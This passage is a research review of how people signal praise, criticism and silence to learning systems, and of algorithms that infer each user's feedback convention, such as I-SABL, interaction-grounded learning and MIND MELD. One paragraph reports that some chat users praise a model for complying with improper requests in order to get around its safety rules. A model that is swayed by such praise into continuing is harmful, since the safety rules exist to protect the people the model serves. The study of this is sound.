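All three readings assume that a signal gives the learner information. Psychologists have often assumed instead that praise works like food, which the learner wants, and that the learner repeats whatever produces it. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that counts against this. A mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them long after the mentor has stopped reading. If the student had only been working for praise, the habit should have faded.

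A teacher may use praise to communicate which actions are correct, or may expect the learner to treat praise as a reward to collect. For a single choice, both ideas predict the same feedback, so Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a task with several steps. A dog starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid and should walk up two tiles and right two tiles to reach a house, keeping off the garden tiles in between. A teacher who uses praise to communicate will naturally praise each correct step. But a dog that only wants praise could walk three steps along the path, cut back through the garden and start again. It would collect four praises and two scoldings on each lap and never go into the house. A teacher who expected this would either save the praise for reaching the house or punish steps into the garden more heavily.

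In the first experiment, 39 people rated single steps by 24 different dogs on a scale from −1 to +1. Of these, 36 left a loophole that let a dog gain reward overall by walking in laps, and the average lap earned +1.20. Most people said a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, so they did not think dogs were indifferent to praise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half used physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and half used only words. About as many people left at least one loophole in each group, 36 of 40 in the first and 35 of 40 in the second.

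Ho and colleagues grouped people with similar ratings and found two groups of 17 and a mixed group of five. The first group praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the target-action reading predicts. The second praised any step onto the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house. That looks like the approval reading, because being on the path is acceptable even when it is not the best move. Only one person's ratings suited a dog that chases praise. The group sizes are not firm, since the later article measured similarity differently and got groups of 15 and 16, with eight people left over.

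People with the same instructions split about evenly between two conventions. The second group may instead have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the direction, or they may have expected it to know the difference between path and garden. Misunderstanding the goal probably isn't the main reason, because most of the group mentioned the house when they described the goal beforehand. The experiment could not identify people who give feedback based on relative improvement, because every step came from a new dog with no history.

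In further experiments, people taught one dog that improved over several simulated days, and their praise faded but did not disappear. In the longest version, with 41 people, the average praise for a correct step on the path had fallen from roughly 0.9 to 0.4 by the time the dog had been perfect for seven days. A strict relative-improvement teacher would have stopped praising by then, and a strict target-action teacher would not have cut back at all. The average could mean that everyone praised about half as much, or that about half the group stopped praising and the rest carried on as before. An assistant would need to know which, because in the second case silence would be a sign of good performance only from some users.

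These experiments also support one assumption of the relative-improvement reading, that people know how the learner usually behaves. In the first experiment, people's estimates of the dog's ability closely matched its true ability (average correlation 0.95). They were worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before (0.44). But they had watched every step the dog took, which a new user of an assistant has not.

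### Partial credit

People can also disagree about what makes one failure better than another. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues) studied this with the card game Set. Cards vary in number, shape, colour and shading, and three cards form a set if each of these features is either the same on all three or different on all three. Each board had 12 cards and exactly one set. A robot made several wrong picks on each board before finding the set, and 36 people scored every pick from 1 to 10, with no instructions on how to score.

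Suppose the robot picks two of the three correct cards on one board, but its third card breaks the rule on every feature. On another board, it picks none of the correct cards, but its three cards satisfy the rule on three of the four features. Someone who counts correct cards will prefer the first pick, and someone who counts satisfied features will prefer the second.

Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's 34 scores, using only those two counts. Seven people gave statistically significant weight only to the rule features, nine only to the correct cards, and 20 to both. The formulas explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores on average, so people were quite consistent within the session. These groups are approximate, because a small weight can easily fail to reach significance with only 34 scores.

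A strict target-action user would give every failure the same score, but none of the 36 did. Their scores depended mostly on fixed features of the pick, which fits the approval reading, although a ten-point scale probably encourages people to give graded scores. The results also show that "approval" is too vague to be a complete hypothesis. One email user might score a draft by how close it is to the version they would send, and another by how many of their style rules it follows. An assistant that confused the two would misinterpret a 7 even if it had correctly inferred that the user was scoring by approval.

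The difference had a large effect on learning. Georgiou and colleagues used each person's formula to score picks on 10 million smaller boards, then trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On average, the networks found the set on 62.9% of new boards, with a range from 3.2% to 100%. Guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time, so the worst network had learned almost nothing, even though its teacher was consistent and wanted the right outcome. The teachers nearly always gave correct picks top marks, so the problem was mainly how they scored wrong picks. One likely reason is that a network can compute the rule features from the three picked cards alone, but can count the correct cards only if it has already found the set.

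People who knew machine learning, AI or the game did not produce significantly better teachers, though 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Another limitation is that the networks learned from the formulas instead of from real people, who might have changed their scoring when they saw the robot failing to learn.

### Corrections in real conversations

People usually use a chat assistant to get an answer, and they teach it only incidentally. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 223 conversations between users and various language models and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. The examples below illustrate the paper's categories of feedback and are invented for the late-delivery email.

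| What the user does | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 | "Write a short email about the delay" |
| Asks for something missing | 24 | "Does it give the new date?" |
| Says it is wrong and how to fix it | 18 | "No, the delivery is on Tuesday" |
| Says only that it is wrong | 13 | "That's not right" |
| Praises the answer | 9 | "Great, thanks" |

Estimates of how often people give feedback depend on what counts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found some in about a third of conversations, compared with about 4% in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues cite. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at conversations with more than one exchange, and most of their cases were rephrased requests or follow-up questions, which contain no explicit judgement. Liu and colleagues used the same categories to label every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and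 found feedback in more than half. The categories are not easy to apply, and an assistant will find some of these messages ambiguous too. When two of the researchers labelled some of the same conversations, their agreement on the exact type was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the chats, criticism of some kind outnumbered praise by about ten to one, the reverse of what the laboratory studies found. Volunteers training the cartoon dog were far more likely to withhold criticism than praise, and Huang and colleagues' participants leaned towards praise. Nam and colleagues, however, also found that developers expressed negative feelings to a coding assistant more readily than positive ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users criticize more than they praise because correcting a model helps them get what they want, while thanking it usually doesn't.

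Chat users let many errors pass without comment, so they probably aren't punishment-focused users, whose silence means approval. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their results with 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot, in which other researchers had marked 48 errors. Users had given feedback only 11 times, so at least 37 errors drew no comment. Loftin and colleagues define people who rarely praise and ignore most errors as inactive. That strategy appeared in only three of the 227 volunteer sessions, but it may be normal in chat. The comparison is rough because the chatbot was old and the figures combine many users, but it is still a good reason not to treat silence as approval by default.

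Users in chat can also give praise mainly to influence the next answer. When Liu and colleagues read the requests that had led to praise, they found that users often praised a model for going along with an improper request. Some were trying to get around its safety rules and used praise to encourage it to continue. None of the three readings covers such praise well, because all three are ways of reading a signal as a sincere judgement.

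A correction may also apply only to the person who made it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a language model decide whether each correction should apply to everyone who asked the same question. It classified 47.9% of the corrections that way, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. So about half of real corrections seem to depend on the particular user or situation. The correction may not show which, since someone who asks for a vegan recipe could be vegan or have a vegan guest.

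The same study measured how much different kinds of correction help. The researchers planted errors in good answers and asked models to repair them. A small model succeeded 49% of the time with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. A larger model went from 86% with no feedback to 96% when told how to fix the error. With corrections from real conversations, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small one's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable, because a model judged whether each problem was solved and human checkers often disagreed with it. They also leave out personal corrections, where feedback probably matters most, because a model can often find a factual error without help but can't work out that there will be a vegan guest.

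Researchers disagree about how noisy this feedback is. Liu and colleagues found that using the content of users' complaints to improve a model helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame how such studies usually measure success, by having another model choose the better answer. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the user's problem, the judging model chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the small one. If judging models miss what users asked for, poor scores are weak evidence that the feedback was useless. But this doesn't answer Liu and colleagues' point that praise for improper requests is itself a misleading signal.

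### From the laboratory to an assistant

In the laboratory, people with the same goal and the same instructions gave different feedback, and this is the laboratory result most likely to hold in everyday use. It appeared with buttons, sliders and ten-point scales, and in tasks where the goal was completely clear. Everyday requests are vaguer, so people probably differ at least as much there. Silence should also be ambiguous in everyday use, since it was even more ambiguous in the chat data than in the laboratory.

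These proportions should not carry over to ordinary users. The share of reward-focused sessions was 55% in one group and 11% in another doing much the same task, and feedback in real chats tends to be critical. Laboratory participants also had reasons to respond that ordinary users lack. They had agreed to teach, some were paid for the learner's success, and in several studies they had to give a rating to continue. Sharma and colleagues cite workplace research which found that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and social drawbacks.

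The interface also affects how people give feedback. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of chat assistants about what stops them from giving good feedback, then built a chat interface with aids to make it easier. Twenty people tried both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. So part of what looks like a personal convention is a response to the tool, and someone who only writes "wrong" in one interface might explain the problem in another.

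Loftin and colleagues showed that most trainers keep one strategy for a few minutes, and Georgiou and colleagues' formulas suggest that people score consistently within a single visit. The biggest gap is that none of these laboratory studies tested whether the same person gives feedback the same way a week later or on a different task. The chat studies can't answer this question either, because they mostly count messages and conversations instead of following individuals.

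## Inferring the convention and the task together

Most of the dog trainers kept one strategy throughout a session, which lasted a few minutes. If the email user is as consistent, the assistant can treat the convention as fixed but unknown and infer it along with the task (here, the user's preferences). It has to infer both at once because both are unknown at the start and each is evidence about the other.

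Bayesian methods can already combine several kinds of feedback when the preference is the only unknown. *MAVRL* (2026) gives each kind of feedback its own explicit likelihood and uses them all to infer one shared reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour. Combining them improved the results in simulations with synthetic feedback, but the paper leaves feedback from real people, whose judgements may be inconsistent or depend on context, to future work. When the user's convention is also unknown, each of the assistant's hypotheses has to include a convention as well as a preference.

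### Two unknowns and two signals

Let t be a possible preference, c a possible convention, and s₁ to sₙ the signals the user gave to drafts a₁ to aₙ. The joint posterior is the probability of each pair of t and c after those signals:

P(t, c | s₁ … sₙ) ∝ P(t) × P(c) × P(s₁ | a₁, t, c) × … × P(sₙ | aₙ, t, c)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the assistant still has to divide each result by the total for all pairs. Multiplying P(t) by P(c) assumes that what people want is unrelated to how they signal, which is convenient but may not be true.

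Suppose the user praises a medium draft early on, when the assistant mostly writes long drafts, and again later, when it mostly writes short ones. The three conventions start out equally likely, and the user gives the opposite of the intended signal 10% of the time. We also assume the user never stays silent, to keep the example small.

First, suppose the user has already told the assistant that shorter is always better. The long, medium and short drafts are then worth 2, 6 and 10, as before. An approval user would intend to praise the medium draft both times, so the probability of two praises is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A relative-improvement user would intend to praise it early and criticise it late, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A target-action user would intend to criticise it both times, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Dividing each by the total of 0.91 gives a probability of 0.89 for approval,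 0.10 for relative improvement and 0.01 for target action after only two signals.

Now suppose the user has said nothing about length, and short and medium are equally likely to be best. If medium is best, the three drafts are worth 2, 10 and 6. The assistant has six hypotheses to compare.

| Best draft | Convention | Early praise | Late praise | Both | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Approval | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 24% |
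| Short | Target action | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Short | Relative improvement | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 3% |
| Medium | Approval | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 24% |
| Medium | Target action | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 24% |
| Medium | Relative improvement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 24% |

Adding up the rows for each convention gives 0.49 for approval, 0.27 for relative improvement and 0.25 for target action. The signals are the same as before, but the assistant can no longer tell much about the convention from them, because users of all three kinds praise the best draft as long as it beats what the assistant usually writes. They respond differently to a middling draft, but the assistant can't tell which drafts are middling until it knows what the user wants.

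It can still choose the next email sensibly. The rows where medium is best add up to 73%, so it should write a medium draft. If it had picked approval, the most likely convention, and ignored the others, it would have given short and medium a 50% probability each, since an approval user would praise the medium draft in either case. Averaging over the conventions is therefore better than settling on one early.

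The assistant would have learned more from other signals. If the user had praised the medium draft early and criticised it late, the probability of the relative-improvement convention would be 71%, and the probability that short is best would be 79%. If medium were best, the late criticism could only be a mistake. The assistant would learn less if the user made more errors. With an error rate of 30% instead of 10%, the probability of the approval convention would be only 62% after two praises, even if the assistant already knew that short was best.

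### How I-SABL gives silence a meaning

The example left out silence, which an assistant gets most of the time. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues introduced Inferring Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (I-SABL), an algorithm that learns what a trainer's silence means while it learns the task. They tested it with the cartoon dog.

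I-SABL models a trainer using three probabilities. With probability ε, the trainer misjudges whether an action was right. If the trainer thinks it was right, they stay silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praise it. If they think it was wrong, they stay silent with probability μ− and otherwise criticise it. The last two columns below show the results for a reward-focused trainer, with ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9.

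| Signal | Probability if the action is right | Probability if it is wrong | Right, reward-focused | Wrong, reward-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| Criticism | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Praise is 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, and this ratio is the same for any trainer with this error rate because the factor (1 − μ+) cancels. Criticism is likewise 19 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. The algorithm can therefore interpret praise and criticism before it has any information about the trainer's strategy, but the meaning of silence depends on that strategy.

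I-SABL starts with what it can interpret. Praise and criticism show which actions are right in some situations. The algorithm then checks how often right and wrong actions in those situations met with silence, which shows the trainer's strategy. The strategy gives silence a meaning, so the algorithm goes back over all the silences and revises its view of which actions are right. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, a procedure called expectation maximisation. On each pass, it picks the action in each situation with the highest score:

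score = w × (praises − criticisms) + v × silences

Here w is the logarithm of (1 − ε)/ε, which is 2.94 when ε is 0.05. The weight v is the logarithm of the corresponding ratio for silence, averaged over the silence rates the trainer might have, with rates that fit the history so far counting more. If the algorithm were certain the trainer was reward-focused, v would be −1.82, so eight silences would count about as much as five criticisms. For a punishment-focused trainer v would be +1.82, and for a trainer with equal silence rates it would be zero.

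The algorithm applies what it learns about silence in one situation to others. Suppose the assistant has learned from emails about deliveries that this user is reward-focused. The assistant then writes a long draft of its first invoice reminder, and the user says nothing. If the three lengths were equally likely to be right beforehand, the probability that the long one is right falls from 33% to about 8%.

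However, I-SABL infers only part of a convention. It learns when the trainer responds, but assumes that each situation has one right action, as in the target-action reading. It therefore treats more praise for an action as stronger evidence that the action is right, not as a sign that it is better than another acceptable action. Loftin and colleagues also ignored the strength and number of signals, arguing that a trainer might press a button harder or more often out of frustration, or to comment on the dog's overall progress. That is reasonable for a task with two buttons and a clear goal. For the email user, the assistant would have to consider every combination of the four training strategies, the three readings, and the preferences it thought possible.

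Loftin and colleagues compared I-SABL with a version of the algorithm that ignores silence and doesn't infer the trainer's strategy. Twenty-six people trained at least one dog to the end. I-SABL learned the correct response to all 12 rat positions in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the simpler algorithm. But the two did not differ significantly in how quickly they reached 50% or 75% correct. The inference only helped once the algorithm had received enough praise and criticism, which is a serious drawback with a new user.

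This group also suited I-SABL unusually well. Most participants had experience with dogs, and 62 of the 83 sessions began with a reward-focused strategy. In an earlier study with fewer dog trainers, the algorithm that ignores silence reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions. I-SABL would probably have had a much smaller advantage with the Mechanical Turk workers, who mostly used a balanced strategy.

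The simulations show more clearly how much feedback the inference needs. A learner moved around a 15-by-15 grid while a simulated trainer taught it to reach one of 48 goals and to avoid none, one or both of two kinds of obstacle, which made 192 possible tasks. The table shows the average number of steps before the learner ranked the correct task first.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | Ignoring silence | Told the strategy in advance |
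|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44.4 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Reward-focused | 68.7 | 152.8 | 65.0 |
| Punishment-focused | 76.2 | 190.9 | 51.3 |

Inferring the strategy of a reward-focused trainer cut the number of steps by more than half and was almost as fast as knowing the strategy from the start. Inferring made no real difference with a balanced trainer, who rarely stayed silent. It was also much safer than guessing, since a learner that assumed the opposite strategy usually failed to learn the task. However, the simulated trainers followed exactly the model that I-SABL assumes, so real people would probably be harder to learn from.

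I-SABL still needed tens of interactions rather than a few. In principle, eight error-free yes-or-no answers could single out one of 192 tasks, if each answer ruled out half of the remaining ones. I-SABL needed far more because trainers make mistakes and because many steps are right for several tasks. The reward-focused trainer gave 54 explicit signals. The developers in Nam and colleagues' study expressed a recognisable feeling about eight times in nine weeks, and at that rate 54 signals would take more than a year. The punishment-focused trainer gave only 15, because I-SABL learned to take silence as approval, but the learner still had to act 76 times while the trainer paid attention.

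### Signals with no known meaning

I-SABL assumes that praise is good and criticism is bad. *Learning from unlabeled interaction frames*, Grizou's doctoral thesis, drops even that assumption. It compares the problem to a maze with several exits, one of which hides a treasure. You know the way to every exit but may open only one. An old man who knows the right exit calls out a direction at each junction, in a language you don't speak.

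Each possible exit implies a translation of the old man's words, and the right exit is the one whose translation makes them consistent. The same reasoning applies to the unlabelled buttons on Grizou's vault.

Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), built an algorithm on this principle for noisy signals such as brain activity. For each candidate task, it labels every past signal "correct" or "incorrect", according to whether the machine's action was right for that task. It then hides each signal in turn, learns from the others what "correct" and "incorrect" signals look like, and tests whether that knowledge predicts the hidden one. The task whose labels give the best predictions is the most likely, and the machine accepts it once it is sufficiently more likely than every other task.

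This is a substitute for the full joint posterior, which has no simple formula when signals vary continuously. Grizou and colleagues also considered searching directly for the task and meanings that best fit the data, but found this unreliable because neighbouring goals require mostly the same moves and "correct" and "incorrect" brain signals overlap.

Consistency alone is not always enough to identify the task. Grizou and colleagues show this with a T-shaped world where the goal is at either the left or the right end of the top bar. Suppose the machine only moves left and right along the bar, and the user gives one kind of signal after each move to the left and another after each move to the right. Either the goal is on the left and the first kind of signal means "correct", or the goal is on the right and it means "incorrect". Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more moves along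 the bar would not show which is right. Under this inverted-meaning symmetry, reversing both the goal and the meaning of every signal leaves the data unchanged.

Moves along the stem of the T have the opposite problem. Moving up is right for both goals, so the machine can learn from these moves what the signals mean but not where the goal is. It needs moves on the stem to learn the meanings and moves on the bar to use those meanings to find the goal.

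Suppose a user replies "noted" to every short email draft and "I see" to every long one. They may like short drafts and say "noted" when pleased, or like long drafts and say "noted" when displeased. If the assistant then misspells the client's name and the user replies "I see", that phrase probably signals displeasure, because nobody wants the name misspelled. With a 10% error rate and equal starting odds, there is now a 90% chance that the user prefers short drafts.

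In most worlds no single action has the same meaning under every hypothesis, so the machine cannot start with the stem. Grizou and colleagues' planner looks for actions where the expected signal differs most across the candidate tasks, each with its own translation, and gives more weight to the more likely tasks. In simulations on a five-by-five grid with 25 possible goals, this was faster than planning only around uncertainty about the goal. A machine that always headed for the most likely goal rarely learned which goal was right. Random moves did fairly well, but Grizou and colleagues think that was because the grid was so simple.

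They then replayed brain signals they had recorded from people watching a device move towards or away from a goal. Standard systems usually require a calibration session of up to 40 minutes. After calibration on 200 to 400 signals, these systems identified the first goal correctly between 23% and 76% of the time, depending on signal quality and calibration length. The uncalibrated method made no mistakes about the first goal, because it did not choose a goal until its confidence was high. This could take a very long time with poor signals. In tests with artificial signals that a trained classifier could sort with less than 60% accuracy, the method had not reached a decision after 500 steps.

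The first task takes the longest. In one run with brain signals of 80% accuracy, the method took 85 steps to identify the first goal and 49 more to identify the second. Once it had identified the first goal, it could work out what all the earlier signals had meant and start the second task with a partly learned translation. Similarly, a convention that an email assistant works out on one kind of email should help with the next. The algorithm did not begin comparing goals until it had 44 brain signals, each consisting of 34 numbers. An email assistant might need fewer signals, because words and clicks are much easier to tell apart than brain activity.

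Replayed recordings cannot show how people react to a machine that is still guessing, but the thesis reports that several people controlled a virtual device with their brain signals without calibration. In *IFTT-PIN* (2024), 24 participants entered a PIN using buttons whose meanings they had chosen without telling the machine. They were about 1.4 times slower than with a similar method whose buttons had known meanings, and they were faster when they came back 21 days later. Grizou (2022) suggests in *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* that such interfaces could adapt to each user's preferences during use. However, a PIN user has deliberately chosen what the buttons mean and is trying to be consistent, while an email user may not even know that they have a convention.

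### Rare rewards as a way to break the symmetry

Recommender systems face the symmetry too, and they cannot list every possible task. Maghakian and colleagues sorted simulated users with opposite vocabularies using an algorithm called personalised interaction-grounded learning (IGL-P). It breaks the symmetry by assuming that the user would be indifferent to more than half of the items if the system chose them at random.

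IGL-P uses the user's response to predict which item the system showed. Suppose an assistant picks at random from ten styles for writing an email, so each has a probability of 10%. The user loves one style and is indifferent to the other nine. An indifferent response raises the probability of each of those nine styles only from 10% to 11%, while a delighted response raises the probability of the loved style from 10% to 100%.

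Maghakian and colleagues prove that an indifferent response can never more than double an item's probability, as long as indifference covers more than half of what the user sees and each response has one definite meaning for that user. If x is the user, a the item and y the response, the rule is therefore:

P(a | y, x) > 2 × P(a | x) → the user was not indifferent

A response does not have to be rare to pass this test. It only has to depend strongly on what the system showed.

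The assumption can fail badly with the email user. Suppose the assistant chooses each of the three lengths equally often, and an approval user is content with medium and short drafts but dislikes long ones. A contented response raises the probabilities of medium and short from 33% to 50% each, which is less than double. A complaint raises the probability of long from 33% to 100%. The simplest version of IGL-P, which has only two states, would treat the complaint as the sign of satisfaction and learn to write long emails.

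Maghakian and colleagues saw a similar failure in real data, where the two-state version sometimes pursued obviously negative signals. They added a third state, so a user can be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied. The doubling rule cannot distinguish satisfaction from dissatisfaction, so the designer also has to bring back a small amount of known meaning by identifying at least one signal that is definitely negative, such as a dislike.

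In a simulation of news recommendation built from Facebook data, the three-state version of IGL-P used the angry reaction as its negative signal. The other systems counted either emoji reactions or comments as success, as Facebook had at different times. IGL-P served the readers of five news outlets about equally well, while the other systems did well with some groups and badly with others. All simulated readers of an outlet shared the same way of responding, so the algorithm learned the conventions of five groups rather than individuals.

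The most realistic test used data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. Compared with the service's own hand-designed measure of success, the two-state version raised dislikes by about a third. The three-state version had about 7% more clicks, 3% more likes and 7% more dislikes, but the margins of error for all three included no change. Maghakian and colleagues say in their discussion that the three-state version outperformed the hand-designed measure, but these figures show only that it did about as well, which is still impressive for a method without access to that measure. The test covered millions of interactions, and they did not report how soon the system learned how any one person gives feedback.

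*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) gave the first mathematical guarantees for this setting. The guarantees require two conditions that distinguish satisfaction from dissatisfaction. First, for every user, the probabilities of satisfaction, summed over all K actions, must total at most some number α below K/2. Second, the best action must satisfy the user with probability greater than α/(K − α). With three drafts and α = 1, for example, the best draft must please the user more than half the time.

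Under these conditions, and if the algorithm's models are flexible enough to represent the truth, the total satisfaction lost over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from a small logarithmic factor. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since halving the guaranteed average loss takes roughly eight times as many rounds. They also found that the sharp doubling rule is fragile when the system has to estimate the probabilities, because a tiny error near the threshold can turn "indifferent" into "satisfied", so their version replaces the threshold with a gradual slope.

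In one experiment, the learner saw a handwritten digit and named it. If the learner was right, it received a picture of the next digit up, and if it was wrong, the next digit down. A picture of a 4 therefore meant "right" after a 3 and "wrong" after a 5. After 60,000 rounds, the better of the two algorithms named 90.3% of new digits correctly without ever seeing a label.

The other experiment was closer to how an assistant is used. The learner chose among five answers to a question, one from a strong language model and four from a much weaker one, and then read a reply from a simulated user. It spent 10,000 rounds choosing answers at random to learn what the replies meant, and took another 10,000 to learn to choose well. One language model played all the users, so the variation came mostly from the questions. No individual user would sit through thousands of random answers, so a guarantee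 of this kind is useful to a service with many users but does little for a new user on the first day.

### What quick inference needs

All these methods depend on a few premises, and they need many more signals when one of them is weak. The first is that the user's true convention is among the hypotheses. I-SABL can represent any pair of silence rates, but only for a user with one right action in mind. Loftin and colleagues' simulations also left out inactive trainers because they were rare in the user studies, though such users may be common in chat. Adding more conventions makes it more likely that the right one is included, but each addition spreads the prior more thinly and gives the assistant another explanation to rule out.

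The assistant can distinguish the conventions only if they also predict different signals for the actions it actually takes. If short is best and the assistant writes only long and short drafts, an approval user and a target-action user will both criticise the long ones and praise the short ones, so the assistant could not tell them apart even after a thousand drafts. The ambiguity is harmless while those are the only choices, but it matters once the assistant tries a medium draft.

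The third premise, that the user is consistent, is the hardest to guarantee. One of Loftin and colleagues' participants at first rewarded every correct move and ignored mistakes. As the dog improved, this person began rewarding only some correct moves, at random, so silence gradually stopped meaning "wrong". I-SABL cannot represent such a change. Maghakian and colleagues accept that their assumption of consistency is not always true, but say the problem becomes intractable if a user's signals can depend on the content in any way. Grizou and colleagues raise the possibility that people also change their signals when they think the machine has misunderstood them. This would happen mostly at the start, when the assistant needs consistency most.

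Finally, the assistant has to know part of the task already. The fastest results came from short lists of possible tasks, either 25 goals on a grid or 192 combinations of goals and obstacles. Nobody can list everything a user might want from an email. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) avoids the list by giving a robot another measure of success, such as a reward for sorting an object correctly. When the robot finds out which action works in a situation, it also learns what the person's gesture in that situation probably meant. It can then use the gesture in situations it has not mastered.

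This approach has a weakness when two routes through part of a maze are equally good. If the robot discovers one while the person is pointing to the other, it learns the wrong meaning for the gesture. The same weakness applies to emails. An assistant knows some of the task in advance, such as that the delivery date must be right and the client's name spelled correctly. Reactions to those points can reveal how a user signals, because each has only one acceptable answer. Reactions to length or tone are harder to use, because several versions may be good and the assistant doesn't know which one the user has in mind.

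## Learning from earlier users what a new one may mean

An assistant with many earlier users can use the conventions they followed to estimate which one a new user is likely to follow. Suppose there are two possible conventions, and each signal favours the user's true convention by three to one. Starting from even odds, the assistant needs three signals to be more than 95% sure. If nine in ten earlier users followed the first convention, it needs only one signal from a new user who also follows the first, but five from one who follows the second. The average number of signals needed falls from 3 to 1.4, but the number for users in the minority rises from 3 to 5.

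Data from earlier users can also show which habits tend to occur together. The joint posterior above relies on the assumption that what people want is unrelated to how they signal it, but a prior learned from many people doesn't need that assumption. If users who edit drafts lightly also tend to ignore small errors, one light edit from a new user is evidence about what that user's silence means.

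Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks or users so that it can learn a new one from little data. The training can produce a good starting point for adapting a model to the new user, a short list of numbers (a vector) that describes each user, or a general ability to use feedback within a conversation. Most of these methods adapt to what a new user wants but assume that everyone gives feedback in the same way. The closest work to learning how each person gives feedback is a study of people correcting a simulated car.

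### A vector for each person's style of correction

In *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), people taught a car to reach an orange ball without hitting anything. Each person watched the car drive and turned a steering wheel to show how it should be steering. Some people turn the wheel too far or not far enough, and some turn it too early or too late. These habits are part of a person's convention because they determine how the judgement "it should have gone left" becomes a wheel position.

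Ben, the email user who wanted 150 words but cut a 400-word draft only to 250, has a similar habit of making 60% of the cut he wants. An assistant that knew this could interpret his other edits. If he cut a 300-word draft to 210, it would infer that he wanted 150. The assistant would not need to know whether Ben trims lightly out of laziness or because he expects it to continue, as long as he always makes about the same share of the cut.

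That share is hard to find out, since Carla made the same edit but wanted exactly 250 words. MIND MELD avoids this problem by using calibration tasks with known answers. Schrum and colleagues prepared 16 recorded drives, some successful and some not, and used planning software to calculate the ideal wheel position at each moment. Every participant corrected the same recordings. Because the right corrections were known, the system could attribute any consistent error to the person's style.

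The neural network has three parts. An encoder reads the wheel positions from shortly before to shortly after each moment and summarises them as z. Including later positions helps it handle people who correct late. A second part takes z and the person's vector w, and predicts the error

d = o − a

where a is the person's wheel position and o is the ideal one. Adding the predicted d to a gives an improved correction. The third part tries to recover w from z and the predicted d. Training penalises the network when this fails, so it cannot simply ignore w and treat everyone alike. The vector has to carry information about how this person's corrections go wrong.

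Schrum and colleagues trained the network together with the vectors of 76 people, then froze the network. For each new person, the system started with the average of the 76 vectors and adjusted only that vector to fit the person's calibration drives.

The method improved the calibration corrections by 55% for the original 76 people and by 37.6% for 42 new ones. The more important test was whether the car then learned better on a course outside the calibration tasks. Each of the 42 people taught three cars, in random order. One imitated the person's own driving, one used DAgger (a standard method that takes corrections at face value), and one used MIND MELD. The MIND MELD car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as the DAgger car and 2.6 times as often as the imitating one. Its lead over DAgger was larger with people who corrected late (a correlation of 0.36), which suggests that the gain came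 from adjusting for style. People also found it less work to teach than the DAgger car, even though they did the same thing with both.

This is good evidence that data from earlier users can help a system interpret a new one. It also suggests that a system has to watch how people correct it, because it can't infer much from their backgrounds. The vectors correlated at about 0.5 with how far and how early people turned the wheel, but at only 0.19 with their video game experience. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) reports a pilot study of 34 people that found a significant link between the vectors and gender, but none with driving experience or any of five personality traits. The sample was too small to rule out moderate effects of driving experience or personality.

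Calibration takes time. Each new person drove around the simulator for several minutes, practised on four recordings and corrected 12 more before teaching the car anything. An email assistant might similarly need the user to correct a dozen drafts for which the user's ideal version was already known. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023) added a network that predicts a person's style during the teaching itself, without known answers. They used it mainly to coach people to give better demonstrations.

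Known answers also require everyone to want the same thing. The pilot paper gives the example of a driver who prefers the scenic route. MIND MELD assumes that the shortest route is right, so it would treat this driver's preference as a fault in their corrections. It avoids inferring preference and convention together by removing preference from the calibration tasks. The method also covers only part of a convention. It assumes that everyone is trying to show the right action, as on the target-action reading, and that they distort it consistently. It does not cover praise or silence. Schrum and colleagues expect people's styles to change over a longer period, and most of their participants were students.

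### New preferences, fixed convention

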